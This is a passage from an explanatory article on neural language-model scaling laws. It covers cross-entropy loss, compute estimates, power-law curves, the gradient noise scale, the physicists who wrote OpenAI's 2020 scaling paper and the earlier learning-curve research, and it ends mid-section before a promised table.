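# Physicists, neural scaling laws and the scaling bet at OpenAI and Anthropic

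## Language-model loss, compute and power laws

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that gives a neural network's error as a function of its size, the amount of training data, or the computing power used in training. The best-known scaling laws come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and describe language models, the systems behind such chatbots. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published a formula for each of the three quantities in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Both lead authors had trained as theoretical physicists. OpenAI used the formulas to plan GPT-3, its large model of 2020, and several of the authors soon left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

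### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Given the start of a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The model's penalty, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives the first three words, and its penalty depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 on the correct token gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, 0.1 gives 2.30, 0.01 gives 4.61, and 1 gives zero.

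The loss, or cross-entropy loss in full, is the average of these penalties over all the tokens in a text. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03 nats per token. A lower loss means better predictions. The penalties use logarithms because the model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. In this example the product is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, and its negative logarithm is 3.10, the same as the sum of the three penalties.

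Training a model to lower this number is called pretraining. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. It starts with a model with random settings, which predicts each token of a sequence from the ones before it. The training program computes the loss and adjusts the settings slightly to make the sequence more probable, then repeats this over a very large body of text. Researchers hope the regularities the model picks up will carry over to other text, so they usually report the loss on text held back from training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

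The loss also measures compression. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty for a token is in bits, and Greene points out that it equals the smallest number of bits needed to store the token for a reader who has the same model. A token with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a token with probability 0.1 takes 3.3. A better predictor is therefore also a better compressor of text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats prediction and compression as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

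Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The loss of 1.03 in the example gives a perplexity of 2.8, so the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. The "log-perplexity" on the vertical axis of some recent charts is the loss.

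Two losses are comparable only if the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) are the same. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this difficulty about comparing companies' figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For example, if a model's total loss on a passage is 300 nats and the tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 3.0 nats per token. With a tokenizer that cuts it into 75 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has a loss of 4.0.

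### Parameters, tokens and compute

The usual measure of a model's size is N, the number of its parameters, or adjustable settings. Nearly all the models in the 2020 paper were Transformers, the type of neural network that underlies most language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and N is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of their width. OpenAI's GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, so its N is about 1.5 billion. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters from N. These form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The table adds about 80 million parameters to GPT-2, but in a very small model it can be a large share of the total.

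D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C, the compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole training run takes. To a good approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2N operations. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. The estimate leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model has in view, which is small for models as wide as these.

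In the compute formula, D must count every token the model processes, including repeats. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run took 250,000 training steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is 131 billion tokens in total, so the model went over the 22.9 billion tokens of text almost six times. If a developer uses every token once, D equals the number of tokens in the dataset.

Because the totals are so large, the paper gives them in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work done in 24 hours by a machine running at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training a model of GPT-2's shape on the standard schedule would take 6 × 1.47 billion × 131 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or about 13 petaflop-days. The unit measures work rather than elapsed time, so thirteen such machines could do the job in about a day.

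After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later training lets it access that knowledge.

### Power laws and how to read them

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For a loss L that falls as some input X grows (X can be N, D or C), the formula is

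L = (X₀/X)^a.

The exponent a sets how steeply the loss falls. The constant X₀ sets the height of the curve and equals the input at which the loss would be 1.

If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the input multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 4.00 would go to 3.57 with ten times the input, 3.18 with a hundred times and 2.83 with a thousand times. Each 11 per cent reduction takes ten times as much input as the one before. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the input. Whether that is good news depends on the value of a given reduction in loss and the price of additional input, neither of which the formula gives.

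Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = a × log X₀ − a × log X,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. This is why papers on scaling plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic. On such axes equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 petaflop-days is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. If the points lie on a straight line, a power law describes them over that range, and a steeper line means a larger exponent. One can read the exponent off any two points: divide the logarithm of the ratio of the losses by the logarithm of the ratio of the inputs.

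On such plots, a small vertical gap can correspond to a large horizontal one. With an exponent of 0.05, reducing the loss by 1 per cent takes about 22 per cent more input, so two lines that almost touch can represent training methods that need quite different amounts of input. X₀ is also easy to overinterpret. In the example it is about a trillion times the starting input, far beyond anything in the data, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

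An exponential decline differs from a power law, though people often call any fast change exponential. In an exponential decline, adding a fixed amount of input multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, and the curve is a straight line only if the loss axis alone is logarithmic. On log-log axes it bends downwards increasingly steeply.

A power law can also end in a floor:

L = E + (X₀/X)^a.

The second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E. On log-log axes this curve looks straight at first and then flattens. The table compares invented examples of the three shapes, all of which start at a loss of 4.00 and reach 3.57 when the input has grown tenfold.

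| Input, as a multiple of the start | Power law | Power law with a floor at 1.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.21 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.91 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 0 |

The exponential curve separates from the others at once. The two power laws are only 0.03 nats apart at a hundred times the input and 0.08 at a thousand times, so with noisy measurements over two or three powers of ten it may be hard to tell whether there is a floor. The curve without a floor has an exponent of 0.05 and the curve with one has 0.083, although they nearly coincide at first. Comparing exponents from two papers therefore requires checking which formula was fitted in each.

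A language model's loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "I tossed a fair coin and it came up", the best possible prediction is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. The irreducible loss is the average loss of an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probability of every continuation. More parameters or data can reduce only the loss above that level. The irreducible loss differs from one kind of text to another, and researchers have to estimate it, typically as the constant E in a fitted curve. The basic formulas in the 2020 paper have no such constant. Kaplan and colleagues noted only that performance has to flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

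### The authors of the 2020 paper

Four of the paper's ten authors had doctorates in physics: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Dario Amodei. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research.

Kaplan studied physics and mathematics at Stanford and earned his doctorate at Harvard, according to *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, which funds doctoral students in the sciences. His thesis was on holography, an idea from string theory that a theory with gravity is equivalent to one without gravity in one fewer dimension. He spent about fifteen years as an academic physicist and became a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In May 2016, well before he worked on AI, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked him how to interest physicists in AI research, particularly in reducing its risks. According to the meeting notes, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan,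 May 24, 2016* (2016), he expected that physicists would be hard to persuade that work on the risks could have a large impact.

By early 2018 Kaplan was spending part of his time on machine learning, having grown frustrated with the pace of progress in physics, according to the Chinese trade publication TMTPost (*这届AI大佬，都是学物理的*). Wikipedia's *Jared Kaplan* gives 2019 as the year he joined OpenAI, but *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) already listed his affiliation as both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI in December 2018. He was therefore working with OpenAI before 2019, and may have begun part-time and committed more fully that year.

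McCandlish earned degrees in physics and mathematics at Brandeis, then went to Stanford for a doctorate in high-energy theory. Shortly before starting there in 2012, he listed string theory, gravity and the early universe among his interests in a US Department of Energy profile (OSTI, *Samuel Russel McCandlish*). He had also worked on the collective behaviour of self-propelled particles. He came to OpenAI in 2018 in its first class of Fellows. Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, describes the programme as a six-month apprenticeship that took people from beginners in machine learning to core contributors, and mentions theoretical physics as one of the fields whose expertise had proved useful. As a Fellow, McCandlish worked with Kaplan and Amodei on the 2018 paper about how many training examples a model can usefully process at once.

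Henighan's physics doctorate is also from Stanford. His homepage, *Tom Henighan*, lists a job as a machine-learning engineer at Beehive AI, then work on scaling laws at OpenAI, then Anthropic. He was at OpenAI by January 2020, when the scaling paper came out.

Amodei had worked in AI the longest of the four, and his physics was the closest to biology. For his doctorate at Princeton, he worked on statistical-mechanics models of neural circuits and built devices to record from nerve cells, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*. After a postdoc at Stanford's medical school, he moved into deep learning, first at Baidu, where he was a lead author of the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2, and then at Google Brain. He moved to OpenAI in 2016, according to TMTPost. He became vice president of research there and gave guidance throughout the work on the scaling paper.

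Of the other six authors, Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford wrote the optimised Transformer code, and Jeffrey Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford prepared the text datasets. Gray had come from the chip and software company Nervana Systems, where he wrote low-level code to make neural networks run faster on graphics processors. OpenAI announced his and Amodei's arrivals in the same notice.

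## Phenomenological laws, and what physicists brought to machine learning

A phenomenological law is a formula that summarises measurements without deriving them from an underlying mechanism. The ideal gas law is the standard example:

P × V = n × R × T.

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature above absolute zero and n the amount of gas. R is a constant with the same value for every gas. If a piston squeezes a gas into half the volume at the same temperature, the pressure doubles. Anyone with a thermometer and a pressure gauge can check this and use it to design an engine without knowing that molecules exist.

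Engineers used the gas law before anyone could explain it. Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI, recalls the history in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. About two hundred years ago, the builders of steam engines worked with thermodynamics, a theory of large-scale quantities such as pressure and temperature. Physicists later used statistical mechanics to explain these quantities by the motion of molecules. In this theory, pressure is the average push of the molecules on the container walls, and temperature measures their average energy of motion. The gas law can be calculated from the theory, which makes it a derived law.

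A derivation shows where a law should fail. The simple derivation of the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. In a cold, dense gas, the molecules take up a significant part of the space and pull on each other, so physicists expect errors there and can calculate corrections. Someone who had only the formula and some measurements at ordinary pressures would not know to expect these errors.

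The scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 are phenomenological. Kaplan and colleagues say in their first caveat that they have no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws. They write that without a theory, it is difficult to tell when to trust them.

A time trend is even less well explained than a scaling law, because its input is the calendar date. For example, the evaluation group METR found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to startup founders and students, presented this next to the loss curves as another scaling trend. But a developer can test a scaling law by training a model of a chosen size, and can't test a time trend this way because nobody can choose the date. METR's trend combines the effects of spending, hardware and new methods, so a change in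 any of them could alter it even if every scaling law still held. When an audience member asked why task length grows exponentially, Kaplan said he did not know. He suggested that a model that catches one more of its own mistakes might get twice as far, and added that "those are just words".

### How a physicist looks at a learning curve

According to Kaplan, physics trained him to look at the big picture and ask naive questions. In the 2010s people often said that big data was important, so he asked how big the data should be and how much it helped. Researchers had also noticed that larger models did better, so he asked how much better, which he called "the dumbest possible question".

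He also wanted to know the exact mathematical form of the answer. When AI researchers told him that learning converges exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law or quadratic. The form affects whether a much larger model is worth paying for, because an exponential decline in loss would be almost over after a few multiples of the present size. Kaplan also values precision because researchers who know the slope of the line can tell whether a new method improves it. A better slope gives a developer an advantage that grows as compute increases.

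Another habit is to try different variables until measurements from different systems fall on one curve. Kaplan and colleagues arrived at the 2020 paper's definition of model size this way. When they counted all the parameters, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on the total. When they left out the embedding table, models of different depths fell on a single line, except those with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions. They also adjusted their measure of compute. Their standard runs had all used the same batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments), which was inefficient for some models, so they calculated how much compute an efficient run would have needed. Plotting the loss against that improved the fit somewhat. The risk of this approach is that the variable that gives the tidiest line over the measured range may not be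 the right one beyond it.

Finally, physicists leave out detail that barely affects the result. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count and found that the loss changed by only a few per cent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. That difference is negligible for finding the overall trend, but it matters more to a company paying for the training, because at an exponent of 0.05, a 3 per cent lower loss takes about 80 per cent more compute. Some details mattered more. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

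Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that their formulas might be analogues of the ideal gas law, because both relate large-scale quantities without depending on most of the microscopic details. They hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying the "thermodynamics" they had observed. Kaplan later said in Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023) that networks and datasets are so large that a kind of law of large numbers makes the outcome of training predictable.

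Neural scaling laws resemble gas laws in their repeatability. In the 2020 experiments, retraining the same model from a different random start changed the loss by only about 0.02 nats, much as two litres of air at the same temperature and density have the same pressure. A law of large numbers explains why a result is stable, but not why it should be a power law or what the exponent should be. The gas constant is also the same for every gas, while the constants in the language-model formulas change with the tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues said they did not know which of their results were universal and which came from the structure of language.

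None of this required advanced physics. Kaplan says he was not literally applying quantum field theory to AI. The only technical tool he mentions is treating a network's matrices as very large, an approximation mathematicians also use.

### The gradient noise scale

The group had already tried this approach on a narrower problem in 2018, when McCandlish and colleagues studied batch size. At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss on those examples would change as each parameter changes. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A company with many processors can divide a large batch among them and process more examples per step in the same time, but at some size the extra examples stop helping. Developers had trained image classifiers on batches of tens of thousands of images, and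 an agent that played the video game Dota 2 on batches of more than a million observations. They found the limits mostly by trial and error.

The answer depends on how much the examples disagree. Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all possible data. Each single example gives a gradient that differs from G at random, and averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of this noise by B. The simple form of the gradient noise scale is

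B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

Here tr(Σ) is the variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all the parameters, and |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter, its true gradient is 2, and the single-example gradients have a variance of 400. The noise scale is 400/4 = 100. With a batch of 100 examples, the variance of the average gradient is 4, so the typical error is 2, as large as the true gradient. Estimates from a much smaller batch are mostly noise, while most of the examples in a much larger batch are redundant because the estimate barely changes from one batch to the next.

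McCandlish and colleagues derived this from the effect of a single step. If the program moves the parameters by ε times the estimated gradient, then to second order the expected loss becomes

L − ε|G|² + ½ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The term −ε|G|² is the progress from moving downhill. The terms in ε² are the cost of overshooting, and the part with Σ is the extra cost of the noise, which shrinks as the batch grows. Choosing the ε that minimises the whole expression gives the greatest expected improvement from one step:

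ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG.

ΔL_max is the improvement from a step with no noise. If the loss has the same curvature in every direction, H cancels and B_noise equals B_simple.

The trade-off between steps and examples follows quickly if the noise scale stays constant during training. A step with batch size B achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the greatest possible progress, so reaching a given loss takes

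S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B)

steps, where S_min is the number needed with enormous batches. The number of examples processed is E = B × S = S_min × (B + B_noise). With very small batches this approaches its minimum, E_min = S_min × B_noise. Therefore S/S_min − 1 = B_noise/B and E/E_min − 1 = B/B_noise, and multiplying the two gives

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, which in this calculation equals the noise scale. At that batch size both brackets are 1, so training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. The table shows an invented case in which S_min is 1,000 steps and the noise scale is 500 examples, so E_min is 500,000 examples.

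| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11,000 | 550,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 5,500,000 |

Going from 50 to 500 examples cuts the number of steps by more than four-fifths and nearly doubles the computation. Going from 500 to 5,000 cuts the remaining steps by less than half and takes five and a half times as much computation.

In real training the noise scale typically grows tenfold or more during a run, and McCandlish and colleagues obtained the same relation by averaging over steps. They said the derivation contained "many unfounded assumptions", and the case for the formula was that it worked in practice. For example, the derivation considers only the next step and assumes a well-chosen step size, and the simple version ignores differences in curvature that real networks certainly have.

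To test it, they trained models to the same performance at many batch sizes, tuned the step size separately for each, and compared the measured critical batch size with the simple noise scale. The eight tasks covered four image-classification datasets, language modelling, image generation, Atari games and Dota 2. The critical batch size ranged from 20 for a small network that reconstructs pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million for the full five-against-five version of Dota. The noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten.

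The evidence is weakest for the largest case, full Dota. It was too expensive to train at many batch sizes, so its critical batch size is given only as a lower bound, the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using. The noise scale was also clearly too small for the image-generation models and too large for MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. Even a prediction good only to a factor of ten was useful, because the critical batch size varied by a factor of at least 500,000 between tasks and developers had little else to go on.

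The 2018 experiments also identified loss as a good variable for predicting the noise scale. Larger LSTM language models reached higher noise scales than smaller ones, but models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues found the same for Transformers, whose critical batch size depended only on the loss and doubled for every 13 per cent reduction in it. They used this relation to correct their compute figures.

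In OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei said that training neural networks "need not be considered a mysterious art". The compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, and they noted that this growth might be limited by how large a batch could usefully be. They expected this limit to rise, since harder tasks and better models had higher noise scales. They wrote that measures like the noise scale were already widely used to choose sample sizes, and that other researchers had proposed them for deep learning but had not applied them systematically to modern training runs.

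### Learning curves before 2020

The study of how error falls with more training data has a much longer history, and physicists contributed to it early on. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby published calculations of learning curves (error as a function of the number of training examples) in *Physical Review A*. They used statistical mechanics and assumed a very large number of adjustable weights, as the theory of gases assumes a very large number of molecules. Seung and Tishby then worked with two computer scientists, Haussler and Kearns, to make such ideas rigorous. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* gave bounds on the error that could be considerably tighter than those of the established theory in computer science. The curves it derived could also have the shapes of real learning curves, including power laws and sudden jumps.

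In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories turned this theory into a planning tool in *Learning Curves*. They wanted to predict how well an image classifier would do if trained on a full database, without having to train it on all that data. They assumed that with l training examples the test error was a + b/l^α and the training error was a − b/l^α, so that both approached the same limit a as l grew. The two errors add up to 2a and differ by 2b/l^α. On log-log axes the sum is therefore a flat line and the difference a sloping one, and the lines give the values of a, b and α needed to extrapolate to the full database.

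They applied this method to a new version of LeNet, a network that read handwritten digits. Training it on all 60,000 images would take three weeks. They used three measurements with smaller training sets to predict that the new network would make less than half as many errors on the full set as the old one. When they trained it on the full set, the result agreed well with the prediction. OpenAI faced the same kind of decision when it planned GPT-3, with far more money at stake. Cortes and colleagues already had most of the habits that Kaplan describes, including changing variables to get straight lines.

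Research on language took longer to move to larger datasets. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, noted that most methods were still tuned and compared on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. The two Microsoft researchers chose a task in which a program must pick the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Ordinary text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. In a companion paper, they described using a thousand times more training data than anyone had used for tasks of this kind, and asked when the methods would stop benefiting from more. They did not focus on finding a power law, but a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu later remarked that the pair's results appeared to follow one.

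That team, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, came closest to the 2020 results. They trained models on successively larger portions of a dataset, roughly doubling it each time, and looked for the best model size for each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time on graphics chips. The error followed a power law in the amount of data in all four of the areas they tested, with these exponents:

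| Task | Exponent | Reduction in error from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | 8.5% |
| Language model predicting words | 0.066 | 4.4% |
| Language model predicting characters | about 0.094 | 6.3% |
| Image classification (first guess wrong) | 0.309 | 19% |
| Image classification (first five guesses wrong) | 0.488 | 29% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% |

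The two image rows come from the same networks, so an exponent also depends on how one measures error. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues said they could not explain the lower values. Better designs did not change the slopes. Two- and four-layer LSTMs and a quite different recurrent network had almost the same exponent, and a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) shifted the curve for characters down by about 5 per cent without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also fitted a power law for how the best model size grows with the data. They corrected other people's functional forms too, and found it curious that an earlier image study had described a gain as logarithmic. Kaplan recalls asking the same question, but Hestness and colleagues, at a technology company's research lab, had put it in print two years before the OpenAI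 scaling experiments.

The Baidu formulas treated data and model size separately. Four months before the OpenAI paper appeared, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined them. With n training examples and a model of m parameters, the core of their formula is

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c,

where c is a floor. A further factor handles very small models and datasets, which can do no better than guessing. The team, which was based mainly at MIT's computer science laboratory, fitted this to six image datasets and three text datasets. Each fit had at most six adjustable constants and at least 42 combinations of data and model size to match. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a set of Wikipedia articles, Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted the error of larger models from ones with at most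 a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. The average error of the predictions was under 5 per cent. They did not claim to have found the true dependence, only a good approximation. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis that includes this research, begins its chapter on it with a line from the astronomer Johannes Kepler: "Without proper experiments I conclude nothing."

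### How much credit physics deserves

Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu work perhaps the closest to their own and noted that Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a similar formula. Two of the Baidu researchers, Joel Hestness and Heewoo Jun, had commented on a draft of OpenAI's 2018 post. Amodei had earlier worked on Baidu's speech system Deep Speech 2. According to Hestness and colleagues, that system's errors had already fallen as a power law when the team added data to a model of fixed size.

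The 2020 paper made compute a variable alongside model size and data, and used the fitted formulas to calculate how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and longer training. It also covered a much wider range than the experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose largest language model had 41 million parameters and whose largest text dataset had 100 million words. OpenAI's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its dataset had 16 billion words. The paper contradicted the Baidu results on one important point. Hestness and colleagues had found that the data should grow faster than the model, while Kaplan and colleagues found that it could grow more slowly.

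Much of the wider range came from engineering and money. The physicists relied on their co-authors' fast code and prepared text, and on OpenAI's processors. Baidu's experiments had run short of computing power on the largest datasets. Without the code, text and processors, the physicists could have asked the same questions but could not have measured the trend across so many powers of ten. Kaplan gives that range as his reason for expecting the trend to continue.

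Engineers also have to do a good deal of work to get a straight line. When the Baidu language models began to drift above the power law on larger datasets, Hestness and colleagues retuned the batch size and the step size, which usually closed most of the gap. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post based on experience of training models, argues that larger models do not improve as automatically as people now assume. Kaplan says that he mostly uses scaling laws to check whether a training run is broken, because whenever scaling seemed to fail over the previous five years, the cause was a mistake in the training. This is a sensible working rule, and the Baidu team had recommended it in 2017. But it also makes the law harder to refute, because a real departure from the trend would at first look like another mistake.

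Finding scaling trends does not always require a large computing budget. Kaplan praises Andy Jones, a researcher working alone with perhaps a single graphics processor, who found straight-line scaling in programs that play the board game Hex. Jones did not have the computing power to study Go, so he chose a simpler game that showed the same kind of trend. His work is good evidence that the habit is valuable, but not that people need to study physics to acquire it.

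The evidence that physics training helped comes mostly from physicists talking about themselves. In an interview with the Nature and Science Podcast, Kaplan said that AI researchers had become afraid of ambitious claims after the field's early promises failed. As a physicist, he had none of that "collective trauma" and could look at the trend with fresh eyes. This is plausible, but it is an argument for being a newcomer at least as much as for knowing physics. Sequoia Capital asked Roberts whether the number of physicists in AI reflects coincidence, herd behaviour or real suitability, and he said all three. He thinks the methods fit because AI research allows the same quick exchange between theory and experiment. But he also said that physicists who left academia used to go into finance and then data science, and that AI is the latest field to attract them. If many physicists join the leading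 labs, they will produce some of the leading results whether or not their training helped.

Power laws would very probably have reached language modelling without Kaplan and McCandlish. Teams outside OpenAI had published the law for data by 2017 and a joint law for data and model size by 2019. Aran Komatsuzaki had also partly addressed how to divide a compute budget, in 2019 work that Kaplan and colleagues cite. Someone else would probably have assembled the full set of laws within a few years, though this is a guess.

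It is harder to say whether another group would have trusted the lines as much or been able to act on them. The Baidu paper had already said that its results showed the importance of continued growth in computing. At OpenAI, a co-author of the scaling paper was vice president of research.

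## The 2020 scaling laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers to measure how loss depends on scale, and recorded how well each one predicted text it had not been trained on. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table. The team also varied the amount of training text, the shape of the network, the batch size and the length of the passages the models processed.

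The team trained all the models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least three points from other users, a rough sign that people had found the page worth reading. To test the effect of dataset size, the team also trained models on subsets as small as about 22 million tokens, a thousandth of the full 23 billion.

Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. The learning rate, or step size, rose for the first 3,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero. The team recorded the loss throughout each run and used the earlier values to estimate the loss a shorter run would reach.

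They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a general scrape of the web. Losses on these texts fell along with the loss on WebText2, staying higher by a roughly constant amount, so the trends held beyond the kind of page the models had trained on.

### Three power laws

Each of the three laws describes a case in which one input limits the loss and the others are plentiful.

| Limiting input | Loss in nats per token | Effect of doubling the input | Input needed to halve the loss |
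|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5.1% lower | 9,100 times as much |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6.4% lower | 1,500 times as much |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3.4% lower | 1 million times as much |

For the size law, the team trained models on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. For the data law, they trained one network of about 700 million parameters on different portions of the text and ended each run when the test loss stopped improving. Beyond that point a model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to other text. For the compute law, they took the lowest loss any model reached with each amount of compute.

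The training runs gave a compute exponent of 0.057 before correction. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for the runs' inefficient batch size, which lowered the exponent to 0.050, and recommended that figure for predictions. With a thousand times the compute, loss falls by 33 per cent if the exponent is 0.057 and by 29 per cent if it is 0.050.

The data law has the weakest support of the three. The compute law covers eight powers of ten and the size law six, but the data law covers little more than two and comes from a single network. The team tried other curves, such as logarithms, but power laws fitted much better. They excluded one-layer networks from the fits because the loss had a visible bump where the best model changed from one layer to two.

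### Model shape and the embedding table

The size law describes a model by one number, N, so it works only if models with the same N but different shapes have nearly the same loss. The team varied the ratio of width to depth, the width of the feed-forward part of each layer, and the number of attention heads, which look up information from earlier tokens. With N fixed, none of these changed the loss by more than a few per cent.

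This regularity appears only if N leaves out the embedding table, which can hold most of a small model's parameters. A model with 2 layers of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.6 million in its embeddings. Giving it 6 layers triples the parameters in the layers, and by the size law its loss should fall from about 4.3 to 4.0, but its total parameter count rises by only 11 per cent. On a chart of loss against total parameters, the deeper model therefore has a much lower loss at almost the same size, so depth seems to matter a great deal.

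Later evidence on shape is mixed. *Gemstones* (2025), by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, compared 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers. Deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations, but they took considerably longer to train with the usual open-source software. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) lists a study that found diminishing returns from depth. Shape can therefore matter when choosing a design, even though it barely affects a trend that spans six powers of ten.

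### The joint formula for size and data

In practice a developer has both a limited model and a limited amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues combined the size and data laws in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data, and N_c and D_c are the corresponding constants. The team chose this form based on three principles.

- **Rescaling:** A new tokenizer should only multiply the loss by an overall factor. Changing N_c and D_c can absorb such a factor and leave the exponents alone.
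- **Limits:** With unlimited data the term D_c/D vanishes, and the formula should turn into the size law. With an unlimited model it should turn into the data law.
- **A series in 1/D:** For large datasets, the formula should expand into whole-number powers of 1/D.

To see what the series principle means, call the loss with unlimited data L(N). For a large dataset the formula is approximately

L(N, D) ≈ L(N) × [1 + α_D × (N/N_c)^(α_N/α_D) × D_c/D].

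The second term in the brackets is the penalty for overfitting, and doubling the data halves it. The team expected this because overfitting comes from chance features of the training text, and the variance of an average over D independent examples falls as 1/D.

They trusted this principle least. The argument depends on the finite dataset being the main source of random error, but small batches and imperfect optimisation also contribute. They wrote that they would not be very confident the principle applied without measurements to confirm it. Yet it narrowed the choice of formula the most, because a simple sum of the size law and the data law would also meet the requirements on rescaling and limits.

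The formula fitted well, with α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103, except on the smallest portion of the text, where one pass took only 40 training steps. The table gives the losses the fitted formula implies. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

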